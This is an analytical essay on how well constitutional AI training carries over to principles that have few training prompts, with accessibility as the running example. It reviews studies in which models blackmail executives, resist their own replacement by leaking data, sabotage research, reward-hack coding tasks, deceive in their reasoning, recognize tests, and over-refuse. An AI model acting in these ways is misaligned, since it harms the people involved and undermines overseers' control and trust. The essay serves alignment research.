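If principles stay untrained because no prompts cover them, the obvious remedy is to add those prompts. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected the model's responses, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not use the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

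All 10,000 examples showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test, but the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts made the same choice but gave its ethical reasons. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

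Even this success was narrow, since training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment in a broader, held-out automated audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

This counts against easy transfer even within one principle. A principle like "do not harm people or deceive your overseers to get your way" covers the training scenarios, the three tests, and much of the audit, and it had thousands of examples. If training on plain refusals carries over so weakly to similar cases, and training on better refusals doesn't carry over to the audit, then a principle about disability will hardly teach a model to describe charts from the one or two comparisons it might get.

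One reply to the first half of that is that the training data was too weak to test transfer fairly. The model wrote the 10,000 refusals itself, and it already avoided the bad option in 78% of test runs, so most of them probably showed it doing what it would have done anyway. Training on such examples changes a model little. Many of the responses also ignored the unethical option instead of rejecting it, which left the motive unclear. This reply doesn't explain the audit result, where the model trained on reasons also failed to improve. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises people on their own dilemmas, produced better audit results, and this is the best evidence for the view that explanation can replace examples.

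### From chat to tools in other models

The gap between chat and action also appears in models other than Claude. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed cases in six leading models where the model refused in writing while carrying out the forbidden action.

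*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides evidence against this view by showing that refusals trained in chat can carry over to tool use. The study fine-tuned seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. No example involved a tool. In three models, the share of new harmful requests on which the model fetched a web page fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and these models still used the tool normally for harmless requests. The other four runs are inconclusive because training also damaged the models' ordinary use of the tool. This is a pilot study with one run per model, but it rules out the strongest form of the second view, that training in one kind of situation has no effect in another. In the formula, k between a chat and a tool call is above zero and varies greatly between models.

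All of these studies, including the one on Claude 4, concern a missing type of situation rather than a missing principle. Claude's training covered not harming people extensively, but the problem was that it did so only in chats. Accessibility in a constitution trained on red-team prompts is nearly the reverse case. A blind user's request may arrive in an ordinary chat, where the assistant's trained character is strongest, but no example has shown the model how to handle it. That could make transfer easier or harder than it was for Claude 4. Claude 4 could also fall back on the many fictional machines that fight being switched off, whereas the default for a blind user is mostly neglect. Training a model to be considerate in general might overcome neglect more easily than it overcomes a familiar plot, though no one has tested this.

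### Whether developers can fill the gaps

*Collective Constitutional AI* applied the public's principles to a prompt set built for other purposes. The second view implies that developers should instead widen the training set on purpose. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes the general case with an example from computer vision. A network that has learned from forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, since four lies between the training examples. Six tines are riskier, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far from anything in the training set. The essay recommends adding more kinds of decision and more variety in the circumstances that should not affect the decision. For accessibility, more kinds of decision would mean prompts about captions and plain language as well as charts. More varied circumstances would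 mean presenting the same need in a chat, a coding task and a long document, from users who mention a disability and users who don't.

Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence for the second direction. They added more varied background instructions and descriptions of irrelevant tools to their harmful chat requests, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Performance on the agent tests then improved somewhat faster during training. None of these examples required the model to act as an agent, so the result supports both broad training sets and some transfer beyond them.

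Commenters on *Broadening the training set for alignment* raised two objections. The first was that unusual training scenarios may teach a model to recognize tests, as seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The essay's author agreed that the attempt had more or less backfired. The second was that the space of possible prompts is so vast that covering even slightly more of it would either spread the examples far too thin or require many times more data. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that they can't "enumerate and train on every possible scenario".

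The second objection is right about situations but much weaker about principles, because a constitution is a finite list. Two hundred prompts for each of the 75 public principles would come to 15,000, less than a tenth of the number that Bai and colleagues used in 2022. A developer can therefore write prompts for every principle, and on this view has no excuse not to. But 200 prompts for a principle about disability can't cover every way a disability might matter. If they are all chats about reading, and a deaf user asks a coding agent to build a video player, the developer is relying on transfer again.

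## The view that explaining a principle can stand in for examples of it

On a third view, a model that has learned what a principle requires and why needs few examples of it, or perhaps none, because it can work out from the reason what to do in situations that training never covered. A developer who can't write prompts for every way a disability might matter can still write down the principle and the reason for it.

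The case for this view starts from the fact that the same training examples can fit several rules, so they don't determine which one the model should learn. Researchers call this underspecification. Suppose training includes three conversations in which a user mentions being blind and the assistant describes a chart in words. The assistant could be following the rule "put answers in a form the reader can use", "describe charts to anyone who mentions blindness", or "give long answers to questions about charts". All of these rules produce the same three answers, but only the first would help a deaf user who wants a video player.

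More conversations of the same kind would not help because, as with characters, examples that fit two rules equally well leave the odds between them unchanged, however many there are. The outcome then depends entirely on the odds before training, which an explanation can change. Ordinary Constitutional AI doesn't give the assistant this explanation, since the assistant never reads the principles. The strongest version of the view is therefore that sparse examples are a problem mainly because developers never tell the model which principle the examples illustrate.

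### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial dataset of training conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each collection. Before this, the copies had only been pretrained. The method is called model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

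The two models differed on subjects that the cheese conversations did not cover. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values more weakly, so the examples still strengthened those values, even though a model could not tell from them which value was intended.

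Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment approximately on six models, with mixed results. They point out that the documents could work in two ways. A lot of text about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next, or it might change what the model learns from the cheese. Only the second would show that an explanation affects how examples generalize. To isolate it, they measured how strongly each model held a value and calculated

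(documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

A positive result means that the documents and the cheese conversations had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be told apart from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability. In three of the models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

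Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, and they ran each condition only once, so part of the discrepancy may come from their setup. Still, the effect looks much less dependable than the results from the original two models suggest. The effect also concerns ambiguous examples rather than scarce ones, since both Llama models were trained on the full set of cheese conversations. A rare principle has both problems, because it has very few examples and they fit several rules.

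### Replacement, blackmail and the price of an example

The same method did better on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about how an AI should regard its own replacement. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations consistent with the spec. The test resembled the email scenario in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive, and gave the model a chance to prevent its replacement by leaking data or endangering an employee.

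| Training | Misaligned runs, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned runs, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 7% |

Documents without examples did much worse than documents combined with examples. If an explanation could fully replace examples, adding them should have made little difference. The experiment instead supports the weaker claim that an explanation makes each example more effective.

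This result also replicated better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 themselves, they measured 6% misalignment with the documents and 44% without them.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much the documents reduce the need for fine-tuning examples. They kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same rate of misalignment. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less, or 10 times less when the examples included written reasoning. Given enough examples with reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate was close to zero even without the documents, so the documents could not lower it much further.

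It isn't obvious that those ratios apply to accessibility. The smallest fine-tuning set in the experiment had 1,250 examples, all illustrating the spec that the documents explained. That is very different from having two comparisons about blindness among a hundred thousand about burglary and weapons. If the ratios did apply, between two and ten informative comparisons could have the same effect as a hundred, and a rare principle might get that many by chance.

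### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

A spec that gives reasons is longer than one that doesn't, so any benefit might come from the extra detail. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules and what they prescribe. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead broke each rule into many subrules to match the length of the second. They used the same quantity of documents and fine-tuning data for all three.

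Adding subrules or reasons to the bare rules reduced misalignment. Reasons helped more than subrules with one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The public constitution's principle about disability states a rule in a single clause and gives no reason for it. Going by these results, a developer could improve it either by explaining that an answer is worthless to someone who can't read it, or by listing captions, text descriptions and plain language. The list is easier to check. The explanation should help most in cases the list omits, such as a disability nobody thought to include, but testing that would require comparing the specs on those cases.

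In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures" and tries to explain the rules it keeps. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models have to understand why people want certain behavior to apply broad principles in novel situations. The constitution still allows firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Accessibility doesn't fit any of these cases especially well, so Claude would presumably have to rely on judgment there.

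### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Explanations can also go into the examples themselves. After training Claude on scenarios close to the test, Kutasov and colleagues tried conversations that resembled the test less. In these, a user asks the assistant for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The dilemma is the user's, and the assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

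Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment to about 1%, the same level reached with about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The better audit results also came from this dataset.

To produce the advice, the researchers divided the constitution into sections, and Claude wrote and revised dilemmas suited to each one. Claude then answered each dilemma, following an instruction to respond in line with the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

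Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas made no clear difference (misalignment was 2%), but leaving out the final rewrite raised misalignment to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%, so the advice barely reduced misalignment without the rewrite, and the dataset's value must have come largely from what the rewrite added to the answers.

This is good evidence that examples with well-explained reasons generalize broadly, here from giving advice to taking action, but weaker evidence that a model can learn a rare principle without examples. The process begins by going through the constitution section by section, so a section on disability would get its own dilemmas. The method would therefore deal with sparse signal by writing the missing prompts, which is also the remedy under the second view.

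It is also unclear whether the content of the reasons is what matters. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to math. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But in a control where the opening sentence stated only that the question was one of a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Every other filler sentence also raised the rate, though by less, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

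In this toy case, more than half of the improvement did not require any mention of the rule. The "reason" also merely stated the policy, which the model learned to recite just before following it.

Their experiment on animal welfare is closer to a rarely triggered principle, because the model should give weight to animals when they are relevant and otherwise leave them out. The researchers trained models on advice about food, pest control and pets. In one version the answers gave the animals' suffering as a reason, and in another they made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals, and they didn't bring animals into coding questions. However, every training prompt involved animals, and a judge scored the answers for concern, so a model that has learned to voice a reason will score well even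 if its recommendations haven't changed much.

### Training on documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues next tried teaching Claude's constitution directly. They trained base models on generated documents about it and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then on a modest amount of general chat data. With a large, well-made collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The constitution doesn't directly mention the blackmail scenario, and the stories were not about blackmail.

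The model remembered the constitution less well when the researchers turned the documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant gave the same information. They suspect this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, while chat data mostly teaches it how to use them. Training on chats in which the assistant suddenly states unfamiliar facts may even teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

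The stories could explain why the character acts as it does, which a transcript of correct behavior can't. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the researchers don't know which feature of the stories is responsible, and they acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. If so, the result would support persona selection at least as much as explanation.

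One of their reasons for expecting the documents to work is especially relevant to rare principles. They hoped that a detailed picture of Claude's character would make fine-tuning on some of its characteristics elicit the rest. If they are right, and the documents describe Claude as honest, patient and attentive to disabled users, fine-tuning on honesty and patience would also bring out the attentiveness. The disability principle would then need a passage in the documents but no prompts. The drop in blackmail is consistent with this hope, but blackmail grossly violates almost everything in the constitution, so the drop can't show whether fine-tuning on some characteristics also elicited a minor one.

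### Rules that appear only in the documents

Baines and colleagues ran the closest available test. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews under a charter. Seven of the charter's clauses can determine the choice of crew, including one that gives priority to the crew with fewer voyages that year. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents covering all seven clauses, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 correct assignments in which only five of the clauses ever affected the choice. The other two, a weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break based on how often a crew had deferred, were like a principle with no relevant prompts.

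The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully from the examples, with or without the documents. For the two undemonstrated clauses, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Explanation therefore partly substituted for examples, but the models still chose wrongly on these clauses about half the time or more.

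Even that partial success, which looked like learning from explanation, came partly from examples that happened to be in the documents. Half of the documents worked through a concrete case, with named crews and their figures. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with the same amount of general description, the improvement shrank in both models.

A second experiment had worse results. The documents described Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of its unusual rules but not four others. In the 12-billion-parameter model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 16% to 83% during fine-tuning, while use of the undemonstrated ones fell from 48% to 9%. In the largest model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50%. Apparently, fine-tuning on some rules can make a model use others less, even when it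 had learned them from the documents. If the same thing happens with a constitution, long training on burglary and weapons could weaken the effect of whatever a model had read about blind users.

These tests are harsh on the view because their rules are arbitrary. Nothing about the purpose of Python suggests ending every line with two semicolons. A defender of the view can fairly object that such rules have no underlying reasons to explain, whereas accessibility follows from a concern for other people that pretraining text discusses constantly. The experiments are a fairer test of whether describing a rule is enough to make a model follow it, and at best it sometimes is.

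### Knowing a principle and acting on it

The obvious objection to any training on documents is that knowing a principle is different from acting on it. A person can pass an exam on accessibility law and then publish a page that no screen reader can handle, and the coding agents Huq and colleagues studied behaved similarly.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits the researchers wanted it to have. Their early models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers concluded, "Knowledge doesn't always mean internalization." Better documents eventually improved behavior on most of their tests, but fine-tuning on chats that displayed the traits was more consistent.

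Kutasov and colleagues have evidence that knowledge and behavior tend to go together. They compared many experimental models trained on different collections of constitution documents. The models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and did better on the blackmail test. Since fine-tuning after the documents used only a small amount of generic data, the researchers infer that the models had absorbed some of the content and not just memorized it. But the collections differed in size and quality, and a better collection might improve recall and behavior separately. The correlation is also for the constitution as a whole, so a model could know the passage about disability perfectly and still be among the best on blackmail for other reasons.

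Kutasov and colleagues also asked some questions in two ways, once about what Claude thinks and once about what "you" think, and the model's answers differed. The difference remained when fine-tuning included good answers based on the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. Documents mostly teach facts about an AI called Claude, so a principle in them can guide the model's behavior only to the extent that the model treats those facts as being about itself.

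A developer also cannot tell from the text of a constitution which principles will reinforce each other. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicts how training on one affects the other. The rank correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the model's internal activity.

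Documents can also teach a model to overapply a principle. Google DeepMind warns that a dataset full of cases where a situation calls for a trait may teach the model to show that trait all the time. In one early attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, the model began asking for it even in reply to "What is 1+1?". A developer who makes up for a lack of prompts about disability with thousands of documents on the subject runs the same risk, and could end up with an assistant that mentions screen readers to everyone. The team had the most success with a document that also explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to follow them, although they didn't test the effect of that explanation separately. The risk of overapplying a principle may be a better argument for giving reasons than any of the figures on misalignment, because someone who knows why a principle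 exists can also tell when it doesn't apply.

### Stating the principle at the time of use

If a model has learned a principle but fails to apply it, a developer can include the principle in the model's instructions every time. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. The model first answers the request with the whole constitution in its instructions. It then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and revises the answer.

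Bell and colleagues chose principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism" and "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". They tested three models, each with two constitutions of ten or twelve principles, and had a stronger model judge the results. The violation rate fell in all six cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it fell from 47.3% to 13.3% on one constitution, and for GPT-4.1 mini from 10.4% to 2.0% on the other.

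Those reductions are relative to answers that already had the constitution in the instructions, and stating the principles seems to make the biggest difference. On the twelve-principle constitution, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1.68 out of 5 without the principles in its instructions and 4.55 with them. A model can evidently follow a principle quite well when told what it is, but almost never does otherwise.

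This approach makes the number of training prompts nearly irrelevant, and Bell and colleagues suggest it for small or under-served communities, for whom collecting training data may be impractical. But the principles they tested, though new to the models, were not rarely applicable. Almost any answer can include a historical parallel, whereas a principle about disability requires the model to notice the occasional request where it matters. Even when given accessibility instructions, the coding agents in Huq and colleagues' study improved only slightly. The *Reflect* researchers also acknowledge that the judge in their experiments may have favored answers that mention the principles by name.

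The other difficulty is the number of tokens required. On the twelve-principle constitution, the full procedure used five times as many tokens as answering with the principles in the instructions, and the public constitution has 75 principles. To avoid running the procedure on every request, Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of its own revised answers, with the constitution included in half of the prompts. The fine-tuned model averaged 4.60 with no principles in its instructions, about as high as with the full procedure. The stated principles had produced the revised answers, but it took more than a thousand of those answers to train the model to follow the principles unprompted.

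## Whether training on some principles improves behavior under those left out

Suppose a developer trains a model on most of a constitution, leaving out every prompt for one principle, and then tests the model on that principle. If a few examples shape the model's whole character, it should improve on the missing principle nearly as much as on the others. If principles without prompts stay untrained, it should not improve on that principle. If explanation can replace examples, improvement should depend on whether the model learned about the principle in some other way.

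The two closest experiments are from June 2026. One left some kinds of harm out of training, and the other left out whole subjects, such as health.

### From harassment to chemical weapons

Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and fine-tuned it only to be helpful. It then gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests they used from HarmBench, a benchmark of dangerous requests. They trained copies of this model using the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI, without the reinforcement learning that normally follows. A much larger model wrote the critiques and revisions, guided by one of four constitutions:

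- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever the outcome.
- The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and asks for excellent judgment.
- The subordinate one draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and tells the AI to pursue only the goals that humans set.

The researchers trained three models on each constitution. Each model's training set had 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half about safety. The broad model's safety examples covered many kinds of harm, while one narrow model's included only harassment prompts and the other's only prompts about illegal acts.

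Each narrow model also had a left-out category. Claude and Gemini screened 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The same screening of 700 prompts about illegal acts found no misinformation. This table shows how often the models gave harmful answers in the left-out categories. Before safety training, the rates were 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation.

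| Constitution | Chemical and biological, broad training | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, broad training | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Virtue | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

All eight narrow models improved greatly on a kind of harm absent from their safety training. Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment, the converse of emergent misalignment. The strict form of the second view, that nothing carries over to a category without training prompts, is wrong at least for refusing harmful requests.

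The improvement was still incomplete. One way to express it is as a share of what broad training achieved:

(starting rate − narrow rate) ÷ (starting rate − broad rate)

By this measure, training on harassment produced 60% to 78% of the possible improvement on chemical and biological requests, depending on the constitution. Training on illegal acts produced 78% to 93% of the possible improvement on misinformation. These shares are large, but a model that helps with a third or more of chemical and biological requests is still unsafe.

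The researchers screened out only one category for each narrow model, but the results for the other categories also show a pattern. Averaged over the four constitutions, the harassment-trained models gave harmful answers to 6% of requests about harassment, 16% about illegal acts, 27% about misinformation, 32% about cybercrime, and 39% about chemical and biological topics. Good behavior seems to fade as requests become less like the training data, much as bad behavior did in the experiments by Li and colleagues, although nobody measured here how similar the requests were to the training data. Training on illegal acts carried over more evenly, with average rates between 8% and 20% in every category. So with the same constitution and number of examples, the choice of prompts considerably affected how far the training generalized.

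### Rankings that changed away from the training data

After broad training, the virtue constitution produced the safest model overall, with 4.4% harmful answers. The deontological and consequentialist models followed at 6.3% and 7.8%, a difference too small to rank them, and the subordinate model was the least safe at 15.8%. After harassment-only training, the consequentialist model was the safest, with 18.5% harmful answers, followed by the virtue model at 22.0% and the deontological model at 22.8%.

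The constitutions' ranking also changed in the left-out categories. The consequentialist constitution had the worst rate on chemical and biological requests after broad training and the best after harassment training. On misinformation, it did about as well as deontology and virtue after broad training but clearly worse than them after training on illegal acts.

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test how well a constitution generalizes to unfamiliar cases, rather than choose one only by its results on familiar ones. This is sensible advice for rare principles, since they will nearly always apply in situations unlike the model's training data. However, I would not choose a constitution based on these rankings.

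The researchers appear to have trained one small model for each condition. Their significance tests count five answers to the same question as five independent results, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. No constitution generalized best to both left-out categories. The gap between broad and narrow training is far too large for these problems to explain.

The same models also answered questions about 360 statements of moral belief, to test whether each had picked up the outlook of its constitution. Agreement with the deontological statements rose from 63% in the starting model to 96% in the harassment-trained deontological model, and fell to 32% in the harassment-trained consequentialist model. The consequentialist model's agreement with utilitarian statements rose from 61% to 84%. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the models would not have diverged in this way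 if training had selected a generic "good assistant", so it must have selected a more specific character.

That is some support for persona selection, but the training answers rely heavily on each theory's vocabulary. In one example, a user asks how to ruin a coworker's reputation, and the deontological answer refers to inviolable dignity and categorical moral prohibitions. A model trained on 500 such answers will probably agree with a similarly worded statement, whether or not it would act on it. The results for the other two constitutions are less clear because the starting model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, and the broad subordinate model hedged so much that it often took no position.

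### One habit that covers many harms

Safe behavior may have spread for a simpler reason. The starting model rarely refused anything, and all four constitutions lead to refusing requests for help with harassment. Five hundred examples could have taught the model to refuse whatever looks harmful, which it could already recognize from pretraining. It would then refuse to help make a nerve agent just as it would refuse to help bully a classmate. Neither benchmark tested whether the models still helped with ordinary requests, so a model that had merely become quick to refuse would also have scored well.

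Studies of models' internal activity support this explanation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests involve a highly consistent direction, or pattern of activity, across tasks. Steering a model away from a single direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of requests too incomplete to answer. Each kind had a different direction in the model's activations, but strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The paper found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of features and also have features specific to a style or subject. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of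 harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. One general tendency to refuse therefore seems to cover many harms, but not every reason for declining a request.

The habit may also spread unevenly between harms. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared models' activity on matched prompts, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. For each of 11 categories of harm, they separated the signal of general harmfulness from the signal specific to that category. They then added each category-specific signal to the model's activity on harmless prompts. The signals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made models classify many more of these prompts as harmful, while most of the others had little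 effect.

This could explain why training on harassment carried over less well than training on illegal acts. If harassment has a strong signal of its own, a model can learn to refuse it partly by reacting to that signal, which would not help it recognize a request about pathogens. The link is speculative, because Park and colleagues studied three other models and did not train them.

Learning to refuse requests, a habit that several principles may share, doesn't teach a model what to add to its answer when a principle requires it, such as a description of a chart for a blind user.

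Del Pinal and colleagues' appendix describes a case closer to that of a rare principle. HarmBench also includes requests to reproduce copyrighted material, but the researchers dropped these because even their broadly trained models did "quite badly" on them. They think this is probably because their training prompts had no good examples involving copyright, though they add that the constitutions might be at fault. General safety training apparently did not carry over to this category, which the training hardly covered. A request for a few pages of a novel doesn't sound dangerous, so a habit of refusing dangerous requests may not apply to it. The same could be true of a failure to consider a disabled reader, which also doesn't look like harm. But larger models with full safety training did badly on copyright too, so a lack of prompts may not be the whole explanation. The paper gives no figures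 for these requests.

### Fifteen traits in a twentieth of the training

The second experiment trained much more than refusal. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI on 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction, and awareness of power imbalances. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law, education and creative writing. For truthfulness, one conversation might require correcting an unsupported medical claim, and another might require separating measured results from assumed ones. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

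The researchers mixed these conversations into a standard reinforcement learning run, as 5% of the data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard data. The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations that others had built independently, covering deception, dangerous actions by agents, health advice, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

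The model with the beneficial-trait data did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's shorter account, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), names them. Three regressions hardly affect the average, but they matter a lot for rare principles, because a developer who wants to know whether general training can damage a particular behavior needs to know which behaviors it damaged.

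Another drawback is that the model refused more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. On a test about users becoming emotionally dependent on the assistant, refusals rose from 7% to 40%.

More refusals can't account for most of the improvement, however. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a normalized scale. The gain averaged about 0.20 on the seven evaluations that test traits in the training data, and about 0.06, roughly a third as much, on the 13 that don't directly test them.

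The gains were also smaller on prompts from real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on such prompts, and the model improved on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The improvement on these evaluations makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognize artificial tests.

As a further control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward produced significant gains on seven. The conversations alone had taught the model nothing measurable about the traits. A hundred prompts that touch on disability may therefore be of little use if the judge labels nearly all of them under other principles. Rewarding a closely related principle, such as respect, might still teach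 the model more than rewarding general helpfulness does.

### Health alone, and everything except health

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether the gains depended on training and evaluating the model on the same subject. In one run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations in which beneficial behavior was rewarded, and they evaluated the model on other subjects.

It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and performance on one unnamed evaluation got significantly worse. The largest gain described was on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, where the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The score on a general test of misalignment improved from 0.840 to 0.877, but this could be due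 to chance. OpenAI's shorter account says the team found this spread from health to other subjects "initially surprising".

They also did the reverse, removing all health and science conversations from the beneficial-trait data. The resulting model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by physicians. OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, though, and the standard 95% of the run probably included some. The baseline had the same standard data, so the improvement came from conversations about other subjects, but those conversations may have helped the model use medical skills it already had. A model that has never practiced writing for screen readers would have less relevant skill to use.

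These two runs are the best evidence so far for the first view. Rewarding a disposition in conversations about medicine changed how a model handled impossible coding tasks, which on the surface have almost nothing in common with medicine. This should not have happened if the effect of training depended only on how similar the subjects are. The experiments used no document training beforehand, so a model can sometimes generalize from examples of good behavior without first reading an explanation of it.

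### The traits that stayed in

Every run trained the model on all 15 traits, so none tested whether a model can acquire a trait that nobody trained. When the researchers removed health and science, the model still trained on every trait in the other ten domains. Training it to be honest about a business forecast can help it be honest about a diagnosis. The test therefore shows that a trained trait can generalize to a new subject, which in a constitution would be transfer within a principle.

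The paper's term "held-out" can mislead here, because training covered all seven of the traits evaluated and only the test conversations were new. The average score on this evaluation rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The outside evaluations come closer to testing untrained traits, since they weren't designed around the 15 traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, though, that many of these evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies. Truthfulness, deception in written reasoning, and cheating on coding tasks look very different but could all depend on honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that alignment may come down to a fairly small number of broad tendencies. If so, the important question for a rare principle is whether it belongs to one of them. A principle about how to write captions, for example, doesn't follow from honesty.

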